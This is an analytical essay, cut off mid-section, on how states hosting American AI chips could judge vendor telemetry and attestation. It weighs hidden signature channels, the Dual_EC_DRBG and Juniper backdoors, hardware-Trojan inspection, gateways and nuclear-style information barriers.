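These readings contain no prompts or patient records, but an outsider could use them to estimate the size of the host's project and the date it finished. If 1,000 H100-class chips run near full load for 30 days, with their links busy throughout, the pattern suggests a single large training run. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and typically achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that. Over those 30 days, or 2.6 million seconds, the cluster would perform about 1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 2.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 10²⁴ operations,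 roughly three times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

NVIDIA says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. Voltgrid News points out that NVIDIA has not announced when the requirement starts, what happens to firms that refuse, or whether BIS will get data outside audits. But the readings are on an American company's servers, and an American court or a new law might require the company to hand them over.

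NVIDIA's public position has changed quickly:

| Date | Position |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | It cannot track its products after sale |
| July 2025 | Its chips have no backdoors and allow no remote access or control |
| December 2025 | Optional software can monitor chips by location; the hardware has no tracking technology |
| November 2026 | Cloud firms outside the United States must use the software |

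The first entry comes from ActuIA's *Foster Bill*. The four positions need not contradict each other, because software the owner installs differs from a tracker built into the chip. TechSpot notes that the software cannot disable a chip or change its behaviour. Even so, a host that relied on the first position in 2025 would have been wrong about its situation 18 months later, without NVIDIA having lied.

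### From a disclosed function to a hidden one

The CAC treated a public proposal for a reporting function as a reason to suspect a secret one. This inference is partly sound, because a spy would need the same motive, legal power and technical route as the public function. By proposing the law, American politicians showed that they want information from chips abroad and think they can make a vendor supply it. If the function works, the chips also have a reliable way to send identifying information to someone in another country.

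But the bill is poor evidence about chips that already existed. Foster and his colleagues would probably not have known whether the NSA had a secret way into the H20, so they would have had the same reason to propose the bill either way. American conduct is, if anything, evidence against such access. Techzine's *US authorities trace AI servers with hidden trackers* recounts a Reuters report that officials had secretly put tracking devices into shipments of AI chips that they thought might end up in China. The officials would have had little need for those devices if the chips could already report their location.

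An intelligence agency might keep a hidden locating function secret from customs investigators, because using it in a smuggling trial would expose it. The trackers are therefore evidence against such a function, but they don't rule it out. They also give Beijing another example of Americans tampering with shipments, this time to enforce export law.

The bill is stronger evidence about future chips, and the CAC's worry about those is more reasonable, because a government that has made a vendor add one function can make it add another.

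Defenders of location checks reply, correctly, that a documented function is not a backdoor. They can also point to the function's limits. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* found that an early draft of the bill avoided mandatory kill switches, prohibited features that could weaken cybersecurity and left telemetry (the automatic sending of readings) to a later study. According to Transformer's account, a timing check would not expose the data a chip processes.

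This defence also relies on the owner's consent, and it has weakened most on that point because Fleet Intelligence is becoming compulsory for some customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers in the region must join Nvidia's monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. The consent also comes from a cloud company that wants chips, and the government whose ministries rent those chips may never have agreed to the monitoring.

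### Security fear or industrial policy

China also had commercial and political reasons to turn companies away from the H20. It wants customers for its own AI chips, from Huawei, Cambricon and others. At the time of the summons, it was negotiating with Washington over tariffs and export controls. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had said on television that America was selling China its fourth-best chip and wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times later reported that senior Chinese officials found these remarks insulting, and that the remarks contributed to the pressure on companies not to buy the H20.

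This explanation fits the scope of the later measures better than a specific security finding does. A backdoor in the H20 would not justify keeping AMD's and Intel's chips out of state-funded data centres. If the government had found a way for Washington to shut down H20s, one would expect it to order private companies to remove those they already had, but it did not publicly do so. It also approved some purchases of the H200 in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that NVIDIA's chips are unsafe.

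The Chinese embassy's complaint about the American bills in July 2026 also suggests that Beijing did not think the chips were rigged, since a government that did might have been pleased to see Congress stop their sale. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) quotes the embassy as accusing the United States of disrupting supply chains and "hobbling Chinese companies".

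A general suspicion of American hardware explains more of this than a specific finding does. The state could tolerate foreign chips in ByteDance's data centres while keeping them out of its own, much as the United States barred federal agencies from Huawei equipment before it paid private carriers to remove theirs. Excluding every American supplier would then make sense, since they all answer to the same government. China can also replace American chips at a lower cost than most buyers can, and as its domestic chips improve, it needs less suspicion to justify excluding American ones.

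The suspicion is probably genuine, though trade seems to have determined when China acted and how strictly. If so, better evidence from the exporter could answer the security worry, but Chinese officials who want to build a domestic industry would still have a reason to refuse the chips.

### Other states that host the chips

Other host governments have said little in public about the reporting, and their conduct suggests that access to the chips matters more to them. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's most advanced chips if they met strict security and reporting requirements, and both companies accepted. Neither country has a domestic chip industry to fall back on, and G42 had already given up Chinese hardware to keep its American partners.

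The EU's sharpest public objection was to an American plan to cap chip sales to some member states. Two members of the European Commission criticised the plan in January 2025, and the US government dropped it that May. The Commission has since published criteria for its own cloud purchases that include a provider's exposure to foreign law and the origin of its components. These could count against American chips, though Europe has few alternatives. India, whose purchases the plan would also have capped, announced in 2025 that it would develop its own AI processor within three to five years. It continued to buy NVIDIA's processors for its national AI programme.

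The pressure is greatest in Southeast Asia. American rules from November 2026 require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. For *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) interviewed Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American supplier with customers in Malaysia. He worried about "vilifying an entire region", but said his company would gladly promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped customers get approval. He sells the chips, so we can't infer from his answer how a Malaysian ministry would feel about the tool's readings.

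An article in Tech Policy Press argues that location data would be of little use without reliable cooperation from other countries, because a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Some of that cooperation exists. Reuters reported that Singapore has charged three people with fraud over servers that may have contained NVIDIA chips. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit, with 30 days' notice, to send advanced American AI chips out of the country or through it. Malaysian officials carry out this check in Malaysia and need no data from the chip, but the United States has to trust them to enforce it.

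## Whether a chip could leak data through its own attestation reports

Unlike Malaysia's permits, attestation depends on data from the chips, so a host state that accepts it has to judge how much information a report can carry. The health ministry with 1,000 accelerators needed to believe, among other things, that a report contains only what its specification lists and that nothing else leaves the chip. A vendor could include other data in a report without making it longer, and even a report that follows its specification reveals something about the host to an outsider.

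### What an honest report reveals

An ordinary attestation report discloses which chip sent it and what software the chip runs. *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (2020) treats this disclosure as a weakness, because an attacker who knows a machine's configuration knows which attacks to try.

The ministry's chips should answer only yes or no. But each answer still comes from a particular chip at a particular time, and after a year the verifier has 365,000 dated records to compare:

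| What the verifier can record | What it can infer |
|---|---|
| Number of distinct chips | The most computing the host can do |
| Chips that appear or disappear together | Deliveries, and which chips form one cluster |
| Late or missing replies | Restarts, maintenance and power cuts |
| Software versions, if the report includes them | Which known flaws the host has not yet fixed |

The number of chips sets only an upper limit on how much computing was done, because a yes-or-no report doesn't show whether the chips trained a model or sat idle. Fleet Intelligence's utilisation readings would show that. A defence ministry would probably mind an outsider knowing its capacity, though a health ministry may not.

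Direct anonymous attestation has offered a remedy for the identifiers since 2004. It lets a chip prove that it belongs to a group of genuine devices without revealing which one it is. *Preventing Attacks on Anonymous Data Collection* (2018) describes a version that attaches a label to each report. A verifier can match two reports from the same device only if they have the same label. If the ministry's chips used the date as the label, the verifier could confirm that 1,000 different chips had answered today, but could not match their reports to yesterday's.

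An exporter would then learn that a chip was missing but not which one, and customs investigators tracing smuggled chips would want the serial number. The scheme is also complex, and *Trust-in-the-Middle* (2015) notes that most developers chose a simpler arrangement with a trusted third party for that reason.

### What a zero-knowledge proof guarantees

Zero-knowledge proofs can hide much more than a serial number. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) sorts the existing systems by what they prove: that a particular model produced an output, that every step of a training run followed the rules, or that the training had some property, such as added noise to protect individuals' data.

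One system of the last kind, ZKAUDIT, works in two stages. First, the developer publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the training data and the finished model without revealing them, and proves that training on the data produced the model. Auditors can later ask a question about the data, such as whether it includes copyrighted works, and receive an answer with a proof. According to *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), ZKAUDIT supports an image classifier and a recommendation model, both tiny by current standards.

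Cryptographic proofs are still too slow for larger models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) puts the time at hundreds of seconds per query for a model with billions of parameters, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes proofs of training as substantially harder. None of the four vendors that *Beyond Training* (2026) examined offers such proofs. The *Lightweight* design cuts the time to milliseconds by checking a few randomly chosen entries in a record of the computation, but the verifier sees those entries, so the host gives up some privacy. Proving that one hash is on a list of approved software takes much less computation, and an ordinary computer can do it in seconds.

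A zero-knowledge proof doesn't prevent a rigged chip from leaking data. A proof is zero-knowledge if someone who knew only that the statement was true could have produced an exchange that looked the same. The verifier could have produced such an exchange itself, so it learns only that the statement is true. But this definition assumes that the prover follows the protocol, including how it chooses random values. It protects an honest prover from a curious verifier, while the ministry worries that the chip producing the proof is secretly helping the verifier. Such a chip could choose random values that encode a key, and its proofs would still pass verification.

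The ministry could avoid part of this problem by generating the proof on its own computers with its own random values, since the proof is mathematically convincing whichever machine produces it. This works for statements about data the ministry holds, but it can't show what the accelerators ran. For that, the verifier still needs a signature from the chip.

### A valid signature with a message inside

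In the 1980s Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, described how a valid signature could contain a secret message. He had been working on how to verify a ban on nuclear tests, under which a country would allow foreign sensors on its territory. The country would want to read everything the sensors sent home, and their owner would want proof that nobody had altered the messages. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) calls the party that checks the messages the host.

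The proposed solution gave the host a key that could decrypt messages but not create them. The host would decrypt each message, confirm that its contents were as expected, and forward it. Simmons pointed out that the sensor might secretly have two encryption keys, and that a message encrypted with either one would decrypt to the same text. The host would see nothing wrong, but a receiver who knew both keys could tell which one the sensor had used and read one as 0 and the other as 1.

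Digital signatures made this *hidden channel* more practical. Many signature schemes use a new random value each time, so a message has a huge number of valid signatures and the signer chooses among them. Suppose a rigged chip has to leak the bits 101. It signs its report repeatedly, with a new random value each time, until a signature ends in 101, which takes eight tries on average. The host receives a correct report with a valid signature.

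*The Newton Channel*, by Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues, explains that hiding ten bits in a signature takes about a thousand tries, and each further bit doubles the work. It adds that nobody can detect the hidden bits in a single signature, even in principle. If the chip encrypted the bits first, they would look random, so comparing thousands of signatures wouldn't help either.

The channel can carry much more data if the receiver also knows the chip's signing key, because the receiver can then calculate the random value and the whole value can hold a message. In many settings this would be a serious drawback, since anyone with the signing key can forge signatures. But an exporter would hardly mind if its own vendor could do so, and a vendor that installs each chip's secret at the factory could keep a copy. A cautious host should therefore assume that the higher-capacity channel is available.

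Privacy features can make the problem worse. Anonymous attestation and zero-knowledge proofs rely on random values, so they give a rigged chip more places to hide a message.

A leak of even a few bits can matter. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* recounts an American plan from the late 1970s to move 100 missiles at random among 1,000 silos. A Soviet sensor in each silo would report only whether it held a missile. Ten extra bits in a report would have been enough to identify the silo, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and the Soviet Union could then have aimed at the silos that held missiles. The United States never used the plan. ScienceBlogs (2018) cautions that the story comes from Simmons's recollections some 20 years later, and that he may have named the wrong missile.

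### How much could leave

Suppose a chip sends one report a minute with ten hidden bits in each. That makes 14,400 bits a day, or 1,800 bytes. The next table compares this with the wider channel, taken here as 256 bits per report:

| Secret | Size | At 10 bits per report | At 256 bits per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 bits | 26 minutes | 1 minute |
| One patient's file | 10 kilobytes | 5.6 days | 5.2 hours |
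| Weights of a large model | 1 terabyte | 1.5 million years | 59,000 years |

Even if all 1,000 chips shared the work, leaking the weights would take about 1,500 years through the narrow channel and 59 years through the wide one, which makes the reports an impractical way to steal a large model.

Reporting less often does little to protect keys. On the ministry's schedule of one report a day, a single chip would need 26 days to send a key through the narrow channel. But if 26 chips held the same key and each sent a different part, they would leak the whole key in a day.

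A stolen key is useful only to someone who can also get the encrypted data. Crypto AG's owners could, because the NSA was already intercepting the messages. An exporter's intelligence agency might likewise intercept traffic between the ministry and a backup site abroad. If the ministry's records never left the building, the key would be almost useless outside it.

The ministry can therefore reduce its risk without changing the chips by keeping long-lived keys on other machines and giving the accelerators temporary ones. If the keys changed every minute, the narrow channel could leak only about one key in 26. This precaution fails if the chip generates the keys and leaks the internal state of its random-number generator, because the receiver could then work out later keys.

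### Whether public standards prevent this

Crypto AG's weak ciphers were largely secret, whereas attestation has the advantage of using published standards that cryptographers everywhere have studied. *Algorithm Substitution Attacks from a Steganographic Perspective* (2017) notes that, judging by the Snowden files, even the NSA seemed unable to break well-established implementations of the standard algorithms RSA and AES. But it also proves that a dishonest implementation of a public algorithm is equivalent to a hidden channel, so the host still has to find out whether its own chips implement the standard honestly.

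A published standard can also contain a weakness. Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the NSA designed and the US standards institute NIST published in 2006, turns a small secret state into a long stream of random-looking numbers. It uses two public constants, *P* and *Q*. If the state is *s*, the generator outputs *s* × *Q* and replaces the state with *s* × *P*. Whoever chose the constants could have picked a secret number *d* and set *P* = *d* × *Q*. Multiplying any output by *d* then gives the next state:

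*d* × (*s* × *Q*) = *s* × *P*.

As an example with small numbers, let *Q* = 7 and *d* = 12, so that *P* = 12 × 7 = 84, and do all the arithmetic modulo 101. If the state is 5, the output is 5 × 7 = 35 and the next state is 5 × 84 = 420, or 16. An eavesdropper who sees 35 and knows *d* can calculate the same state, since 12 × 35 is also 420, and predict that the next output will be 16 × 7 = 112, or 11.

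In this toy version anyone can find *d* by dividing 84 by 7. The real constants are points on an elliptic curve, where nobody knows a practical way to do the equivalent division. The real generator also drops two of the 32 bytes from each output, so an attacker has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which is easy for a computer.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out the danger in 2007. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) observe in *Dual EC* that the generator was also slower than the alternatives and its output less random. After press reports in 2013 based on Snowden's files, NIST advised against using it. The following April, NIST (2014) dropped it from the draft of its revised standard, citing its own evaluation and a lack of public confidence. Nobody has published *d* for the standard constants, so the case that the NSA knew *d* rests on the generator's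 design and the leaked files.

Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, adopted the generator in 2008, a year after the warning. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* reconstructs what happened by comparing dozens of versions of the software in the company's firewalls. Juniper used its own *Q* and said that a second generator processed the output before anyone saw it. But a programming error kept the second generator from running. The same release lengthened the nonces that the firewalls sent openly, from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker needs about 26 bytes of output to recover the state, so the change made the attack possible.

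In 2012 an intruder replaced Juniper's *Q* in the source code. Anyone who knew the *d* for the new *Q* could then decrypt connections from recorded traffic alone. Researchers confirmed this by installing their own *Q* on a Juniper device and decrypting its connections. The altered software's output looked no different from before, so testing the output could not have exposed the change. An accredited laboratory had certified the product without noticing that the second generator never ran.

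Juniper disclosed the intrusion in December 2015. Its customers included telecoms companies and American military agencies, according to The Star's *Juniper breach mystery starts to clear with new details on hackers* (2021). Juniper told Congress that a national government had converted a mechanism first created by the NSA, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Spy Agency Ducks Questions About ‘Back Doors’ in Tech Products* (2020). CyberScoop reports that investigators suspected hackers backed by the Chinese government of carrying out at least part of the intrusion. A host state that accepts a weakness because it trusts the exporter may therefore also be exposed to the exporter's enemies.

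Publication did help, since outsiders identified the weakness about a year after NIST issued the standard. But Juniper still adopted the generator afterwards and made changes that exposed its output. The researchers recommend hashing random numbers before sending them as nonces, and using separate generators for nonces and keys. Both measures add little overhead, but a host needs access to the chip's firmware to confirm that the vendor has adopted them.

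### Removing the chip's free choice

The simplest defence against hidden bits in a signature is a scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message. *Nuclear Command and Control* recommends the form of RSA that uses no random value. The host checks the signature with the public key, and if it is valid, it is the only one the chip could have sent for that message. RSA has been in use for decades, and its signatures of a few hundred bytes would add almost no overhead to a report. But chips already in service may have keys for other schemes, and governments plan to phase RSA out because a large quantum computer could break it.

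A rule for calculating the chip's random value is not enough to prevent leaks, because the host cannot check that the chip followed it. The rule normally involves the chip's secret key, and a signature made with any other value would still pass verification.

The host can instead supply part of the randomness. *True2F* (Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2018) does this for the small USB tokens that people use to log in to websites. The token and the user's browser each contribute to the random value, and one of them commits to its part before receiving the other's, so neither controls the result. The browser must not have the complete value, because it could use it to work out the token's signing key, but it can still confirm from public information that the token used both parts.

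Their prototype ran on a token that Google employees used, with only the firmware changed. A login on the token took 57 milliseconds instead of 23, and websites needed no changes because the signature had the ordinary format. In the ministry, the server beside each accelerator could take the browser's role, and an extra 34 milliseconds per report would hardly matter. But the vendor would have to write the firmware, and no vendor appears to offer such firmware for an AI accelerator.

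Dauterman and colleagues also removed a less obvious leak. Login tokens often keep a single count of all their logins and include it in every message, so websites that compared counts could recognise the same user. The researchers gave each account its own counter and fitted 100 of them into 6 kilobytes of memory. An AI chip that used one counter for its reports to several verifiers would have the same problem.

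Messages to the chip need similar treatment. A nonce is supposed to be random, so a verifier could hide an instruction in it, such as which key to send next. The two sides can prevent this by making the nonce jointly. If the verifier commits to 1011 and the host then supplies 0110, adding them bit by bit gives 1101, which neither side could have chosen or predicted.

### A gateway that the host runs

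The host can also put its own computer between the chips and the verifier. Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, proposed that the host country act as an "active warden", which both reads and alters messages. In his design, the sender proves that a message is genuine by answering a series of random questions. The warden mixes its own random numbers into the exchange, which destroys anything hidden there but leaves the proof valid.

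The sender in Desmedt's protocol can still leak one bit by deliberately making the exchange fail, but the warden would notice. The sender could also hide something in its public key, though only once. The protocol needs several rounds of messages for each report and a signature scheme designed for the purpose. A gateway can't remove hidden data from an ordinary signature this way, because rewriting the signature would normally make it invalid.

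Recent work on AI verification has mostly considered the opposite danger, a host that hides what it computes. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of methods for enforcing international agreements, expressly leaves out objections based on sovereignty. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, also start from a host that might cheat, but their gateway protects the host's secrets as well:

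1. It replaces every freely chosen field in the headers of network messages with numbers that the two sides have generated jointly, and sets padding to zero.
2. It holds messages back and releases them on a fixed schedule, so their timing carries little information.
3. It computes hashes of the contents and sends only the hashes to the foreign verifier, over a separate fibre.
4. An optical splitter on that fibre gives the host a copy of everything the verifier receives. The host recomputes the hashes from its own data and compares them.

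A hash leaves no room for a hidden message because the data determine it completely. The host also controls when each hash leaves.

Nobody has built the full device. Cankaya and colleagues simulated part of the design in software at 39 megabits a second, and other researchers have built hardware that cleans message headers at 100 gigabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a few engineers for some months, and that the parts would cost less than the labour.

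The ministry's reports would need much less, since an ordinary server can handle 1,000 small messages a day. The server could reject any report with an unexpected field, pad the rest to the same length and forward them all at a fixed hour. The fixed hour would also hide when individual chips had restarted.

Sending replies on a fixed schedule conflicts with location verification, however, because a gateway that held a reply for 10 milliseconds would make the chip seem up to 1,000 kilometres farther away. The verifier can't subtract the delay, because a dishonest host could overstate it. The two sides would need a separate, very short exchange for location, with a nonce they generated together and a reply whose content the chip couldn't choose.

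### Data that leaves outside the reports

Even if a report contains no hidden data, the ministry still has its second worry, that data might leave by another route. The most obvious route is the chips' ordinary output. Small rounding differences in the hardware can make a language model's answers vary slightly even when nobody has tampered with it. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this variation could hide about 0.1 bits in each token, or piece of a word, even if an inspector reran the model to check its answers.

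At 2,000 tokens a second per chip, the ministry's 1,000 accelerators could therefore leak 200,000 bits a second through their answers. At that rate, a terabyte of weights could leak in about 15 months. The accelerators could leak more in a tenth of a second than one chip could hide in a day of attestation reports at ten bits a minute. The exporter would need to see the answers, which is easy if the ministry runs a public chatbot and much harder if only hospital staff can use the system.

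The main remedy is to make the model's calculations exactly repeatable, so that rerunning them reveals any altered answer. Software for this exists, and its makers report little loss of speed. The ministry could rerun only a sample, and 3,200 answers chosen at random would give it about a 96 per cent chance of catching a chip that had altered one answer in 1,000. But it would have to rerun them on hardware without the same backdoor, or in a slow software emulation of the chip.

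Faked breakdowns would leak data much more slowly. At the failure rate Cankaya and colleagues use, a group of 1,000 chips would have about one breakdown every two days, and the timing of each could carry up to 13 bits. Leaking a 256-bit key would therefore take about six weeks. The ministry would see every breakdown but could easily mistake a faked one for an ordinary fault.

All these defences depend on the gateway being the only route by which data can leave the building. The ministry can route its network cables through the gateway without the vendor's help, but it would lose remote repairs, cloud monitoring and automatic updates, so staff would have to bring in each update by hand. A cloud company that cut off Fleet Intelligence might also break the chips' terms of sale.

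Researchers have also shown that isolated computers can leak data through radio emissions, power lines and heat. A network gateway cannot block these routes, but shielding and guards can, at a cost that depends on the building. Radio and heat require a nearby receiver, so they would suit an agency that wanted a key from one important site better than one that wanted to watch thousands of chips.

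## How a host state could check chips it did not build

A gateway can limit what leaves a data centre, but it reveals little about the chips inside. The health ministry with 1,000 accelerators also has to trust that every delivered chip matches the design the vendor showed, and that no later update or government order will change what the chips do. Someone has to inspect the silicon to check that the chips match the design, and whether their behaviour can be changed later depends on who can install software.

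### What a hardware modification is

Engineers build most of a chip's logic from standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits that each do one simple operation, such as turning a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. The design company records the position of every cell in a layout file and usually sends the file to another company's factory. Anyone who can alter the file before the chip is made, including a single factory employee, can swap one cell for another or replace an empty filler cell with a working one. Engineers call such a malicious change a hardware Trojan, and no software update can remove it.

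A hardware Trojan can be tiny. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) took the design of a small open-source processor and found the circuit that controls programs' access to protected memory. Exchanging inverters and buffers in just two places made the circuit grant every request, so any program could have read the secret keys stored in that memory. They did not manufacture the altered chip.

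Factories test every chip by feeding it inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected ones. These tests confirm that the specified functions work, but they do not rule out additional ones. A tester could catch the two-cell Trojan by making a forbidden request. A more careful saboteur would add a trigger, such as a circuit that switches off memory protection only after it receives one particular 64-bit number. Trying every 64-bit number at a rate of a billion a second would take about 585 years. The exporter could later send the number inside an ordinary nonce, unless the host had helped to generate the nonce.

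### What inspectors found under the microscope

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested how well inspectors could find altered cells by comparing finished chips with their layout files. The four chips used came from successive generations of manufacturing.

The researchers could not add Trojans to existing chips. Instead, Moos, who had designed the chips, altered their layout files, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) explains. The inspectors then had to find the mismatches between the chips and the files without knowing where they were. Each chip had ten mismatches, four representing added cells and six representing replaced ones.

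The inspectors milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip until the cells were visible, then took thousands of pictures with an electron microscope. Software joined the pictures, cut them into single cells and compared each cell with others of the same type.

| Process | Cells examined | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
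| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The inspectors found 37 of the 40 changes, and the three they missed were all replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. Dust caused some of the false alarms.

Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same pictures. They averaged 50 examples of each cell type to cancel out blemishes, then compared the positions of the vias, metal connections that look like bright dots. Their method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three the first team had missed. At 28 nm, it cut the false alarms for replaced cells from 343 to 91. At 65 nm, it raised them from 6 to more than 5,000 because bright specks looked like vias.

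The perfect score offers limited reassurance, because the changes were at random positions and a saboteur would choose cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of different cells with identical via patterns on the 28 nm chip, and one such pair on each of the 90 and 40 nm chips. Most pairs had opposite functions, such as an inverter and a buffer. Sharper images of the same kind would not distinguish them. More elaborate imaging might, but it is expensive and hard to apply to a whole chip.

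A willing designer can avoid this problem by leaving out lookalike cells. When the researchers redesigned their 28 nm processor without the nine lookalike cell types, its area grew by only 0.013 per cent. Any swap involving those cells would then stand out. A host could ask a vendor to do the same and check the layout file to confirm it.

### From a test chip to an AI accelerator

The test chips were much simpler than an AI accelerator. The inspectors photographed about one square millimetre of the 28 nm chip, whereas NVIDIA's H100 measures 814 square millimetres and has about 80 billion transistors. At the same speed and error rate, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph one H100, and the original method would raise about 300,000 false alarms. Both estimates are optimistic because the H100's features are much smaller and need closer imaging. Dorschel and colleagues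 expect lookalike cells to become more common as features shrink, though they have examined only one library of cells as small as 28 nm.

Pictures of the cells would also miss a change made only to the wiring above them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests photographing each layer on a separate copy of the chip, using many electron beams at once. That would save time but use up more chips and require more equipment.

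Inspectors could instead concentrate on the part of the chip that handles keys and signs reports. If it covered five square millimetres, one microscope could photograph it in about eight days. But this approach would miss a circuit elsewhere on the chip that copied data before it reached that part.

All of this requires the layout file, which chip companies guard closely. Without it, the ministry could only compare its chips with one another, which might reveal one altered chip among many but not a change they all shared. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a framework for auditing AI whose strictest level includes destructive tests of sample hardware. The framework's developers call that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

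### How many chips the ministry would have to destroy

X-rays can image a chip without destroying it, but seeing enough detail has so far required a particle accelerator. For now the ministry would have to destroy a sample and draw conclusions about the rest.

Suppose a fraction *f* of the chips is altered and the inspectors choose *n* at random. Each chosen chip is sound with probability 1 − *f*, so all of them are sound with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If the examination never misses an alteration, the chance of catching at least one is

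1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If the examination recognises an altered chip only with probability *d*, the ministry should replace *f* with *f* × *d*. With 1 per cent of the chips altered, the chances are:

| Chips examined | Perfect examination | Examination that recognises half | Examination that cannot see the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 39% | 0% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% | 0% |

For a stock of only 1,000 chips the true figures are slightly higher, because each sound chip the inspectors remove raises the proportion of altered chips among those left. At $30,000 a chip, a sample of 300 would cost $9 million and remove almost a third of the ministry's computing power. Photographing the sample at the speed of the 2023 experiment would take one microscope about 1,000 years.

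Sampling works best against widespread alteration, and would probably miss a single altered chip installed where it matters. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes giving every customer a random selection of the devices produced, so that nobody can direct altered devices to a particular buyer. If ten chips in a production run of a million were altered, a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 1 per cent chance of including any of them. The selection would have to stay random until delivery, because devices can be altered once they are addressed to a buyer, as the NSA did with Cisco equipment. Aarne and Petrie therefore also want tamper-evident packaging.

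Checking more chips does not help if the flaw is in the approved design. Every chip then has the flaw (*f* is 100 per cent), but every chip also matches the layout file and passes. A customer who had dismantled 300 of Crypto AG's CX-52M machines would have found that all matched the drawings, because the NSA had put the weakness in the drawings. Both microscope studies assume that the design contains no deliberate flaw. This makes sense for a company that distrusts only its factory, but the host also distrusts the designer, so it needs to review the design as well.

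### A measuring device for two suspicious parties

Nuclear arms control has the most developed methods for two parties who distrust each other but must rely on the same device. Suppose a nuclear-armed state declares that a sealed container holds a warhead it is about to dismantle. An inspector could check this by measuring the radiation from the container, but a detailed measurement would reveal secrets of the weapon's design. If the inspector's government has no nuclear weapons, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids the state to help it learn how to build one.

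An *information barrier* is a device between the detector and the inspector. According to NORSAR (2012), a Norwegian research institute, it compares the measurement with preset criteria and gives only a pass or a fail. The ministry's chips are supposed to do something similar when they return a yes or no about their software.

The inspector needs to know that the device is genuine, since a host could rig it to show a pass for any container. The host needs to know that the device won't leak information, for example by storing the measurement or encoding it in the flicker of a lamp.

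Once the measurement is over, the inspector would like to take the device apart, but the host would rather destroy it because it has handled secret data. They can resolve this by having the host provide ten devices that are meant to be identical. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes the other nine home to dismantle. If the host rigged two or more, the inspector will have at least one of them to examine. If it rigged only one, there is a one-in-ten chance that the inspector used that one and will find nothing wrong with the rest.

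Britain and Norway began jointly developing an information barrier in 2007. According to the UK Government, they used the radioactive metal cobalt-60 in place of weapon material so that both teams could discuss every technical problem freely. Cobalt-60 emits gamma rays at two main energies, about 1.17 and 1.33 million electronvolts. A simple barrier could check for both, show a green light if they were present, and discard all other data.

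In June 2009 Britain and Norway tested two jointly designed prototypes of the information barrier at a mock dismantlement facility in Norway. The UK Government (2010) called this the first field test of the project's technology. Norway played the nuclear-armed host and Britain the inspector, the reverse of their real positions. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative further research* (2015) records that work on the barrier continued until 2015.

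The trials showed that a nuclear-armed state and a non-nuclear one could design such a device together and use it during an inspection without sharing weapon secrets. But the two countries are allies and the container held no real warhead, so the trials are weaker evidence that rivals with something to hide could do the same. Progress was also slow. After eight years, the partners were still working on a device that gives only a yes-or-no answer.

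Such a device is easier to trust if it is simple. In 2019 the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser described a prototype for weapons inspections built around the 6502, a processor from 1975 with only a few thousand transistors. The processor's makers could hardly have rigged it for this use, which nobody had yet imagined. An AI accelerator can't be that simple, but a separate device that checks what it sends could be much simpler than the accelerator.

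### Proposals for AI chips

Researchers have proposed several ways to give both sides more confidence in AI hardware:

| Proposal | Claim it supports | Who must still be trusted | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open designs | The report contains only what is specified; chips match the design, if someone also inspects them | The factory, and the skill of the reviewers | Available for small security modules, not for leading accelerators |
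| Jointly built security modules | The same two claims, for the module | At least one alert partner in the design and production | Early research |
| Separate devices from several countries | The report contains only what is specified | That the countries do not collude, and whatever compares the devices | A concept without a detailed design |
| Host approval of updates | No later update or order changes the chip | The hardware that checks the signatures | Familiar technique, but apparently no AI accelerator requires it |
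| Checks that need no trusted chip | Nothing else leaves the chip and the building | The people who guard and wire the building | Many parts exist, but not a complete system |

### Open and jointly built designs

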